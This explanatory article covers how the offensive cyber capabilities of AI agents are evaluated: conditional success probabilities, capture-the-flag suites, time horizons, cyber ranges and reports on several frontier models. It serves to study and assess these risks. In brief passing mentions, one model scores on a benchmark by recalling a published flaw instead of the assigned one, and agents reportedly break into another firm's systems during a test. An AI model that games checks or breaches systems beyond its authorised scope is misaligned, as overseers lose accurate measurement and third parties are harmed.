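# Measuring and Comparing the Cyber Capabilities of AI Systems, and Why Equal Hardware Does Not Show Who Is Stronger

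## What is compared when AI systems attack and defend networks

Cyber capability is a system's ability to reach a stated goal in attacking or defending computers, and how reliably, cheaply and quickly it does so. For most of the history of computing, this was a question about people and the programs they wrote. Now the strongest large language models, when run in a loop with access to tools, find unknown flaws in widely used software and take over simulated company networks without human direction. AI companies test for these abilities before releasing a model, and governments and specialist firms run their own tests. Readers often use the results to rank who is ahead, and some rank by hardware instead, assuming that two sides with equal chips must be about equally strong. Either kind of ranking means little unless it is clear what the attack consists of, who or what carries it out, and under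 what conditions.

### A small network and the words for what happens in it

Marlow Freight is an invented haulage company with forty employees. Customers book deliveries through a website, which runs on a server that anyone on the internet can reach. The staff laptops, a file server, a payroll database and a directory server are behind a firewall. The directory server stores every employee's account and controls who may log in where. A contractor watches the security software's alarms from nine to five on weekdays.

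A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not mean to allow. Suppose the booking site mishandles one kind of uploaded delivery form. The flaw does nothing by itself. An *exploit* is a program or sequence of steps that uses the flaw to do something, such as run the attacker's commands on the server. A *patch* is a software change that removes the flaw. While the website's maker does not know about the flaw, no patch exists, and security people call it a *zero-day*. Once the maker publishes a patch, the flaw is common knowledge, and every customer who hasn't installed the patch remains exposed. Marlow's safety on a given day therefore depends partly on how soon its one IT employee installs updates.

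*Initial access* is the attacker's first foothold. Here it is control of the booking server, but a password obtained by deceiving an employee would also count. The booking server holds no salary data, so an attacker who wants the payroll database has to *move inside the network*, going from machine to machine and gaining permissions along the way. The directory server is the most important machine on that route because whoever controls it can log in as any user. *Detection* happens when the contractor or software notices some of this activity. It helps only if someone then disconnects a machine or locks an account before the attacker finishes. An *active defender* is a person or system that watches the network and responds during the attack. Marlow has an active defender for 40 of the 168 hours in a week.

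To *harden* a system is to close the easy routes of attack by switching off unneeded services, restricting permissions, and adding protections that make an exploit fail even where a flaw remains. Two systems described as hardened may differ in how well they are protected.

The same terms describe what defenders do. They try to find flaws before attackers do, patch them, shut off routes, watch for intrusions, and restore what they lose. Marlow, a freight company, could make its payroll perfectly safe by unplugging every machine, but then it couldn't take bookings. Any measure of defence therefore has to require that the business keeps running.

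### Model, agent and organisation

The attacker in a test may be a model, an agent or an organisation. A model is the trained network alone, which takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools and acts over many steps. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, memory and instructions. An organisation is the company, agency or gang that runs the agent. It picks the target, pays for the operation, and adds its own staff and any access it has bought or stolen.

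Written questions about security measure the model, or at least its knowledge. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a classification of attack skills by a company that tests AI models, focuses not on knowledge but on practical skill (the ability to apply know-how to reach a goal). Practical skill needs tools, so nearly every published result describes an agent. This applies to single tasks, attacks on a cyber range (a simulated network built for exercises), and contests between systems. It also applies when testers convert results on single tasks into a time horizon (the length of task, in expert working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate).

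Headlines then report the result under the model's name, which can leave out much of what produced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's flagship model in September, describes an example. To test Astra's ability to attack a web browser, OpenAI's experts ran it inside Codex, the company's software for coding agents, with web access and up to 64 subagents working in parallel. They also gave it the browser's source code and standard research tools. The same model with a single thread and no source code would probably have produced a different result.

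Irregular leaves planning and orchestration out of its classification because these abilities are not specific to security, but it notes that weakness in them often limits AI systems. Two agents could therefore get the same score on every listed skill even if only one of them can finish an attack that takes two days.

Organisations are the hardest of the three to test. Irregular also leaves out the use of human agents and purchases on the darknet, and it separately lists what it calls cyber-strengths, which are advantages such as access to a large software maker's internal documentation that can greatly shorten the work of building an exploit. A group with one of these advantages may beat a rival with a better agent. The organisation that supplies a model also controls which safeguards apply to its users. OpenAI notes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the results it charted reflect a restricted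 access programme, Daybreak Blue, and not the default product. To measure a defending organisation, someone has to attack a real company while its staff respond as they would on any other day, because a test of Marlow's security software without the contractor measures only the software.

### Capability as a probability

No one breaks into networks in general. Irregular separates a capability, which it identifies by the goal or the type of action, from a domain, the environment in which someone applies it. Its own example is reconnaissance, which from the open internet is entirely different work from reconnaissance after a foothold inside. A statement about strength therefore has to carry its conditions with it, and the compact way to write them is as a conditional probability:

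P(A reaches G | D, B, T)

The quantity compared is the probability that system A reaches goal G against defender D within budget B and time T. D includes both the network and the people guarding it, so the same network counts as a different defender if different people are on duty on Tuesday morning and Saturday night. G specifies a starting position and an end point, such as "from the open internet to a copy of the payroll database". B limits tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), money or attempts. T limits elapsed time and is separate from B because the defender can change during the attack, for example when patches are installed or a contractor returns to work.

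For a given G, D, B and T, the stronger of two attackers is the one with the higher probability. Changing any of the four may reverse the order. If two systems X and Y each defend their own machines and attack the other's, there are two probabilities to estimate, one for X's attack against Y's defence and one for Y's attack against X's defence. If X attacks better but defends worse, the winner depends on the scoring rules. Hardware affects these probabilities through B and T, and through the earlier training that produced the model, so equal hardware can equalise at most part of the comparison.

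Testers estimate the probability of success as k/n, where k is the number of successes in n runs of the attack. This estimate is imprecise when n is small. An agent with a true success rate of 75% has about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding in all ten of ten runs (0.75 to the tenth power is 0.056), so a perfect record over ten runs does not establish near-certainty.

Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, show how a time limit can change a ranking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run, so they tie on success rate. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*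 (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose Marlow's network were exactly as hard. Its contractor is away for 16 hours on a weeknight and 64 hours over a weekend. Both median runs would fit into the weekend. Only GPT-6.2 Astra's would fit into a weeknight, with about half an hour to spare, so the newer model would have a clear lead on weeknights.

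### What an evaluator must fix before testing

Each symbol in the expression stands for decisions that an evaluator has to make before the test. An evaluator who makes them after seeing the runs can unintentionally choose conditions under which the system they favour wins. The table lists these decisions for an invented test on Marlow Freight and for AISI's test on Zero Energy. The details of AISI's test come from Help Net Security and AISI.

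| To fix in advance | Marlow Freight | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking system: model version, scaffold, safeguards, human help | Agents X and Y, each in its own scaffold, no human help | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, safeguards off, no human help |
| Target: machines, settings, date of last patches | The whole network, with patches up to the first of the month | Corporate, management and research sections, all on the company's premises; patches from before September 2026; one group of Windows protections off |
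| Defender | Security software, contractor on duty | Automated protection on the machines, no person or AI to respond |
| Starting position | The open internet | A machine with network access and no account in the company's domains |
| Goal and proof | A copy of one marked payroll record | The stored credential of the research domain's chief administrator account |
| Budget | $500 per attempt | Median spend of $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra) and $429 (GPT-6 Astra) |
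| Time | 48 hours | Median of 15.4 and 42.6 hours |
| Runs and scoring | 50 attempts each, every attempt counts | Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, Sol in none |

The choices in the rows on proof and scoring can change a result substantially. OpenAI reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, where the agent has to build exploits for 41 known flaws in a browser component. A flaw earns full marks if any one of five attempts ends in full control of the program, which is more lenient than measuring the success rate of single attempts. OpenAI also reports that in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in through a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI treats this as a sign that the score may be inflated. The same exploit would have earned nothing on ExploitGym, another benchmark in the same document, because a judging program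 there checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. A company worried about break-ins would count Astra's exploit as a break-in, while a researcher who wants to know whether the model can work on unfamiliar flaws would count it as a failure. Either rule can be reasonable, but the evaluator has to choose one beforehand.

The starting position can turn a verdict round entirely. Take agents X and Y at Marlow, with invented numbers. X is good at finding flaws in public-facing software and gets onto the booking server in 60% of attempts. Once inside it is clumsy, trips alarms, and reaches the payroll database in only 30% of the attempts that got that far. Y gets in 10% of the time, but from a foothold it moves quietly and reaches the payroll 80% of the time. From the open internet:

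- X succeeds in 0.60 × 0.30 = 18% of attempts
- Y succeeds in 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of attempts

X is more than twice as strong when both agents start outside the network. If the evaluator instead starts them on the booking server, perhaps to save money on runs that never get in, X scores 30% and Y scores 80%, even though the agents, the network, the contractor and the payroll are unchanged. If the contractor is also off duty, so that X's clumsiness doesn't hurt its score, X might lead again from the inside, with 90% to Y's 85%. Which result matters to Marlow depends on what it fears. A firm worried about criminals who scan the internet for weak servers needs the result from outside, while one that expects an employee to give away a password sooner or later needs the results from inside, with the contractor both on and off duty.

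Real systems have similarly uneven profiles, though less extreme ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 short challenges. Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, while Sol averaged 85%. On evasion, the skill of staying unnoticed, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were so few challenges, but Astra had almost no lead on evasion, which is the skill an active defender would test.

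In AISI's test, the starting position changed by accident. The agents were supposed to break into Zero Energy's outward-facing machines and work inwards. According to Help Net Security, a misconfigured router, which AISI disclosed, let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first taking over any outward-facing machine. The measured G therefore starts closer to the inside than the designers intended, which makes the result weaker evidence about an attacker coming from the open internet. The comparison between models is less affected, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same router and still failed every time, although the Marlow results suggest that a change in starting position can affect two agents differently.

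The defender row limits the result more. Peter Haigh is deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, which helped review the design of the range. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he cautions that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI estimated P for only one value of D, a well-built network that nobody was defending. Haigh also thinks that many live company networks are less secure than the simulated one, so the estimate could be too high or too low for a particular firm.

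### OpenAI's Critical threshold as a claim to be made precise

The most consequential public claim about cyber capability in 2026 was that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level OpenAI calls Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines this level and commits the company to safeguards that depend on what a model can do. A model at the lower level, High, needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

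A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", all "without human intervention". It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out complete attacks on hardened targets using novel strategies, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and on 1 September it declared that Astra had met the threshold. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI has since given the same rating to a specialised model. Compared with the checklist, the definition leaves several terms for a tester to define.

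The framework's table of thresholds refers to "reasonably hardened" targets at the High level and "hardened" targets at the Critical level, but defines neither term. OpenAI classed the previous model, GPT-5.6, as High rather than Critical because it could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. When Astra was tested, the agent had a working chain of exploits against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They told Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. If the test had ended after 29 hours, the claim about a hardened browser would have been based on one that was only partly hardened.

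Irregular tested the same model in cooperation with OpenAI and concluded that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In Irregular's browser challenge, the testers had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised web page. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main set but none in the hardest class, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 overall. OpenAI's and Irregular's conclusions can both be true, because the targets differed and very likely the time and the scaffold did too. But neither OpenAI's "hardened" nor Irregular's "fully hardened" is well defined, so a reader relying on those words alone would think the conclusions contradict each other.

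OpenAI wrote a rule for what counted as **"without human intervention"**. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not pass on ideas or influence the direction of the research. The rule is sensible but leaves room for argument. People chose the target, supplied the source code and tools, noticed that the first browser build was the wrong one, and sent the agent back to work. A strict reader would count that last step as intervention. The experts probably corrected their own test setup and gave no help with the exploit, but it would be better for testers to list in advance the messages a human may send.

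The experts' assessment describes success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular adds further zero-days, including one in a widely deployed database system. Whether these amount to "many" critical systems is a judgement, and the framework explicitly allows for judgement based on all the evidence. The word "can" is also hard to assess, because it specifies no success rate. OpenAI's account of the browser and operating-system work gives the successes and the hours but not the number of failed attempts. A single success shows that a model can do something, while repeated failure doesn't show that it cannot. OpenAI accepts this in the framework, which treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. The finding that Astra is Critical is therefore better supported than the earlier finding that GPT-5.6 was not.

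The definition sets no limit on budget or time and does not require a defender. An exploit that took a year and ten million dollars of computing would satisfy it as well as one that took 41 hours. Astra worked on laboratory copies of the browser and the operating system, which no one was guarding. That is a fair way to test the condition about zero-days, which concerns software, but it is weak evidence about the condition on complete attacks, where the target may have staff who respond. AISI's later result on Zero Energy is more relevant to that condition because the agents received only an objective and worked out new techniques on the way, though again no one was responding.

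The wording may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its agents broke into another firm's systems during a test, but the September documents still contain the same two conditions. A testable version would need to be more like this: given one written goal, the source code and no hints, the agent takes control of the current public release of each of ten named products, with all default protections on, in at least half of twenty attempts per product, within 72 hours and $10,000 per attempt.

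## Testing attack skill on single tasks

The quickest way to estimate an attacker's chance of success is to test it on a smaller goal. An evaluator gives the agent one faulty program or website and checks whether it breaks in. Each attempt takes minutes or hours and little is lost if it fails, so the evaluator can run hundreds of tasks and see which kinds of work the agent can do.

### What goes into a suite

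Many of these tasks are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, where only someone who has exploited a security flaw can read it. Submitting the flag solves the task, so a program can score attempts by comparing two strings, and nobody has to judge whether the attack counted. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions, according to AI 2027's *Security Forecast*.

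CyberGym, a suite of 1,507 tasks, uses flaws in real open-source software. According to *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on models trained specially for security work, the agent has to find its way around an unfamiliar code base, locate the flaw, and write an input that triggers it. A program then runs the input to check whether it works. Using a flaw to steal something takes further work after triggering it, so succeeding at a CyberGym task is a different achievement from succeeding at a CTF task.

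The evaluator also has to choose skills and levels. AISI's collection, called the narrow suite, covers finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on websites, and cryptography. The levels run from "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, up to expert. The range is necessary because if every model scores 0%, or every model scores 100%, the results don't show which is stronger. The mix of skills also affects the score. An agent that solves every cryptography task and no web task scores 80% on a suite that is 80% cryptography and 20% web, but 20% if those proportions are reversed. Marlow Freight's weak point is its booking website, so only the agent's score on the web tasks, which is zero, is useful to the company.

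A model may have already seen the answers to a test. Players publish their solutions to old competitions, software makers publish their patches, and models train on much of what is public. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which sets out the design of a newer test, points out that success on a known flaw can mix reasoning with recall. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses flaws for which researchers attested that no specific solution was public, and it lists other protections. One group enters agents in live competitions, whose solutions don't exist yet. Another generates new tasks automatically. A third reads the agent's action logs to separate real exploitation from answers that the agent looked up or came across. But a competition is live only once, and while logs will show an agent searching the web for a solution, they may not show it remembering one, as Astra did with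 a published browser flaw in OpenAI's test.

### Timing human experts

A reader who has never seen the tasks learns little from a score of 60%, so many evaluators also record how long each task takes a human expert. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, developed this method for software engineering. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR recruits several engineers for each task, who get the same instructions and automatic scorer as the AI and typically make about four attempts in total. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of its 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

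Counting only successful attempts can make hard tasks look short. If two engineers finish in an hour and two give up after five hours, the recorded time is one hour.

The choice of people has a larger effect. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) took its human times from Cyber Apocalypse, an online competition in which 8,129 human teams registered and 3,994 solved at least one challenge, but its published horizon is based on the times of the top 1% of teams. A team like that might finish in 20 minutes what takes a competent professional two hours. An evaluator who records 20 minutes instead of 120 for every task will get a horizon one-sixth as long for the same agent. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, relied mainly on the fastest solving times from competitions, and he accepts that this may be a significant reason why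 his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

### From success rates to a time horizon

A time horizon combines the human times with the agent's results. Ten extra minutes are a lot on a five-minute task and almost nothing on a ten-hour one, so the method uses the logarithm of expert time, in which every doubling is one equal step. METR's original version fits this curve for each agent:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

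Here p is the probability of success and t is the expert time in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the right side comes to. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls faster with each doubling of task length. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take log₂ of the expert time for every task.
2. Run the agent on every task, usually several times, and record each success or failure.
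3. Find the α and β that make the recorded results most probable.
4. Set p to 0.8 and solve for t. Since log(0.8/0.2) is 1.386, log₂(t) = (α − 1.386) / β.

Take an invented agent and five groups of tasks, with 20 attempts in each group.

| Expert time | log₂ of minutes | Successes in 20 | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 19 | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 16 | 81% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 10 | 50% |
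| 256 minutes | 8 | 4 | 19% |
| 1,024 minutes | 10 | 1 | 5% |

The best fit has α = 4.30 and β = 0.717. At an 80% success rate the logarithm of the odds is 1.386, so log₂(t) = (4.30 − 1.386) / 0.717, or about 4.06, which gives about 17 minutes. At 50% the logarithm of the odds is zero, so log₂(t) = 4.30 / 0.717, which gives 64 minutes. The agent's horizon is therefore 17 minutes or just over an hour, depending on the success rate the evaluator picks. The method ignores how long the agent itself worked.

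An 80% horizon of 17 minutes is closer to "solves four out of five tasks of this length" than to "solves any task of this length four times out of five", because a model tends to solve a given task every time or never. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts at a task were independent draws at the fitted success rate, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data would be all successes or all failures. They found that 83% were. Marlow has only one booking site, so an agent that fails against it once will probably fail again.

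Equal multiples of a time horizon needn't be equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve instead of a straight line and found that tasks taking humans between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their data come from software engineering, and in a security suite difficulty might level off over a different range or not at all. An evaluator can find out only by plotting difficulty against human time for that suite.

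### AISI's narrow suite and its ceiling

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to the narrow suite. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Each agent gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimates that, within that limit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that resemble those in the suite and take a human expert 16 minutes.

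To measure the pace of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 the horizon appeared to double every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) appeared. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every 8 months, and to 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI checked whether the later estimate depended on a single model by leaving out each in turn, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

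That check can't reveal an error in the human times. If every expert time in the suite were twice its true value, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. If only the times for the longest tasks were too long, the error would inflate the strongest models' horizons most, and progress would look faster than it was. The suite is weakest on long tasks. Only six take eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and AISI has few human baselines for any of the six.

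Two models then solved all six long tasks in the suite. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave only to selected organisations, solved each one on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. Both models were well above the earlier trends, but AISI could not tell whether they were part of a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

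The invented example shows why a ceiling makes horizons so uncertain. Suppose the agent's successor solves everything up to 256 minutes and succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts at the 1,024-minute tasks. One curve through those results falls steeply just past 17 hours. Another keeps the slope of the original agent's curve and gives an 80% horizon of about 77 hours. Both fit almost equally well, because the test has no tasks longer than 1,024 minutes to show where the successor would start to fail. This is why AISI's error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are very wide at the top.

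The token cap makes the ceiling less severe. AISI reports that without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate horizons. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do with more tokens, and they are useful mainly for comparing models under the same cap.

### A second set of horizons

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that Peters helped to start, published its own cyber horizons in 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. With two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon more than tripled. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the researchers' doubling times of 9.8 months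 for frontier models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024.

Much of the gap between Lyptus's three hours and the 16 minutes that AISI found for Sonnet 4.5 arises because Lyptus reports a 50% horizon and AISI an 80% horizon. With the slope of the invented agent, the 50% horizon is nearly four times the 80% one, so three hours would shrink to about 50 minutes. The rest of the gap comes from newer models, different tasks and different experts, and nobody can tell from the published numbers how much each contributes.

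The doubling times agree better. Lyptus estimates 5.7 months and AISI 4.7 over roughly the same period, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. Together these are decent evidence that the length of task these models can finish has been doubling in about half a year or less, though all three estimates use METR's method and so share any flaws in it. The doubling time also depends heavily on the starting date. Moving it from 2019 to 2024 cuts Lyptus's estimate by more than a third.

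The absolute horizons are much less reliable than the estimates of how fast they double. In June 2025 Peters measured a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models of the time, with a doubling time of about five months. At that pace the horizon would have reached 24 minutes after ten months, but Lyptus reported three hours. Models may have improved faster than the trend, and the measurement had also changed. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists the faults of the first attempt: the agents got one try per task, the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks came from CTF competitions. A claim that AI systems "can now do three hours of hacking" therefore needs a much wider margin of error than a claim that the figure is doubling in months.

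### Saturated benchmarks

Models have outgrown many test suites besides AISI's. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* cites a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests built to last for years now saturate within months. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by the end of 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so he has an interest in the claim, but other results support it. On CyberGym, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5 Cyber scores 85.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. According to *Feyospace-v1*, these are the developers' own figures and the scaffolds differ between laboratories, so the 2.5-point gap is no basis for ranking the two models.

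Extra training can also raise a score without a larger model. In the same report, a small model from the Qwen family went from 9.75% to 51.29% on CyberGym after its developers trained it further on examples. The model may have become more skilled in general, or the gain may partly be limited to tasks that look like CyberGym's, and it's impossible to tell which from the CyberGym score alone.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which people had eight hours to attempt the harder CTFs with help from August 2025 chatbots. Both novices and technical users, including those with some security background, found the tasks very difficult. RAND reports that users with no security expertise can now solve all of them with an agent. Solving such a CTF is therefore no longer evidence that a person has expertise.

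### Real software with no planted flaws

Irregular built FrontierCyber to address saturation. The agent faces real phones, routers, databases and programs. Many are current versions with their usual defences turned on where the test allows. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. According to Irregular, each challenge specifies an environment, an objective and a configuration (the agent's starting position, tools, information and budget). The agent still proves success by finding a hidden flag, so the scoring is as objective as in a CTF.

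Without a planted flaw, nobody knows beforehand how hard a challenge is. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as how closely researchers have examined the software and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to chain together, then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. Irregular also records partial progress. On one phone, for example, the testers install an app with a unique name. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are on the phone, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a way past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the objective.

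Real software also changes, and a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September, which makes the same challenge easier. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time. FrontierCyber results can be used to rank two models tested side by side, but not to estimate a doubling time like AISI's.

In September 2026 Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version. Irregular breaks down Astra's 86 successes and Sol's 34 by predicted difficulty:

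| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's lead is large in every band where either model solved a challenge. The difficulty bands look less reliable, because Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Sol's success doesn't fall with predicted difficulty until the Elite band, so a time horizon would be meaningless for it here. The zeros in the Elite band are ambiguous, because a challenge with no planted flaw may have no solution that anyone could find.

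Not all of the 86 successes involved new flaws, because some challenges use old versions of software with known flaws, where the agent only has to build a working exploit. The published total doesn't separate these successes from those that used new flaws. One of the zero-days Astra found, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them.

### From a single task to a whole attack

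Irregular's results for several models show that a model can score well on single tasks and still fail to complete whole attacks. Irregular tests multi-stage operations in a separate suite called CyScenarioBench. Its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex found that the model performed strongly on individual tasks but completed none of the scenarios. An earlier *Model Evaluation*, of GPT-5.2-Codex, suggests a reason, which is that the model knew the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt when something failed. GPT-5.6 Sol later averaged 27% on the scenarios and Astra averaged 59%, although their scores on short network-attack tasks were much closer, at 94% and 100%.

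Compounding errors explain some of this. If an attack has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time and can't retry, it finishes 35% of attacks. At 97% per step, it finishes 74%. A small difference between high scores on single tasks can therefore become a large difference over a long attack.

But multiplying single-task scores can also greatly underestimate an agent's chance of completing a long attack. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) reports that the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested solved 73% of expert-level tasks and completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company, in 3 of 10 attempts. Multiplying 73% by itself 32 times would put the chance of completing it at about 1 in 24,000. Many of the 32 steps were presumably easier than an expert-level CTF, and an agent on a network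 can try again or take another route. With one independent second try at each step, the agent that succeeds 90% of the time would finish 90% of ten-step attacks instead of 35%. METR's unanimous runs suggest that repeating a failed approach helps much less than that, so the benefit depends on whether the agent can think of a different one.

Low scores are somewhat more informative. An agent that fails every web task is unlikely to enter Marlow through the booking site, though it might still get in with a stolen password. Astra's 52% on evasion similarly suggests that it might struggle to avoid detection at Marlow. But a short evasion task has a set beginning and end, while an intruder at Marlow has to stay undetected through every step and decide which machine to try next.

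## Testing attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range tests these choices as part of one continuous attack. The evaluator builds a small company network out of virtual machines, gives the agent a starting position and a goal, and lets it work for hours or days. AISI first adapted public CTF challenges, then switched to its own ranges because the CTFs were not realistic or complex enough and represented defensive monitoring poorly (Ghanem 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Ranges take longer to build and run than task suites, so a published range result usually comes from about ten attempts at one network, compared with hundreds of attempts at many targets for a task suite.

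### Designing a range

An evaluator who wants to turn Marlow Freight into a range would first choose the hosts, which are the machines on the network, and the connections between them. Ghanem writes that AISI's ranges include varied operating systems and realistic network layouts. Both affect the difficulty. If all of Marlow's machines ran the same software, one exploit might open all of them. If every machine could connect to every other, an agent on the booking server could go straight to payroll.

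The evaluator then decides whether to plant a route, which is a chain of deliberate weaknesses such as the faulty upload form on the booking site, a password reused on two machines, and an account with too many permissions. With a planted route, the evaluator knows that the range has a solution, can list its steps, and can estimate how long each would take a human expert. But the agent is then finding weaknesses that somebody put there to be found. Without a planted route, the evaluator secures the network as well as possible, and the agent has to find something the designers missed. Success is then much stronger evidence of skill, but failure is weaker evidence of a lack of skill, because there may have been no way in.

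The choice of milestones also depends on whether the evaluator has planted a route. If so, each step of the route can be a milestone. Without one, nobody knows the steps beforehand, so milestones have to be places the agent reaches ("controls any machine in the office section") rather than techniques it uses. In both cases, the evaluator can mark each milestone with a file that only someone with the right access can read, so that a program can score the attempt as it would score a CTF.

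The simulated network may have no defences, or it may be defended by security software or a team of people. The evaluator must also decide what happens when the agent sets off an alarm. If nothing happens, the agent can try as many attacks as it likes without having to avoid detection.

Finally, the evaluator can score an attempt by how many steps the agent completed or by whether it reached the goal, and the two scores can rank agents differently. Suppose the Marlow range has four milestones: the booking server, a staff laptop, the file server and the payroll database. In ten attempts, agent V always gets as far as the file server but no further. Agent W reaches the payroll database five times and only the booking server the other five. V has the higher average, 3 milestones to W's 2.5, even though only W ever steals the payroll.

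The average number of steps completed is most useful when no agent finishes, because it still distinguishes an attempt that nearly succeeded from one that made little progress. It also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the route. If the evaluator had counted the stretch from the file server to payroll as five steps instead of one, V would still average 3 and W would average 4.5.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

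The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network, along a planted route of 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours, well beyond the twelve-hour limit of its narrow suite. Agents could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

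Those averages make Mythos Preview's typical attempt look better than it was. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of those steps, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. That is only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three attempts it completed.

AISI ran some of the older models only five times at the full token budget. An agent that would complete 20% of attempts on average has a 33% chance of failing all five (0.8⁵) and an 11% chance of failing all ten if given ten. Mythos Preview's distinction as "first to complete" is therefore slightly weaker than it seems, though it also leads on the step averages.

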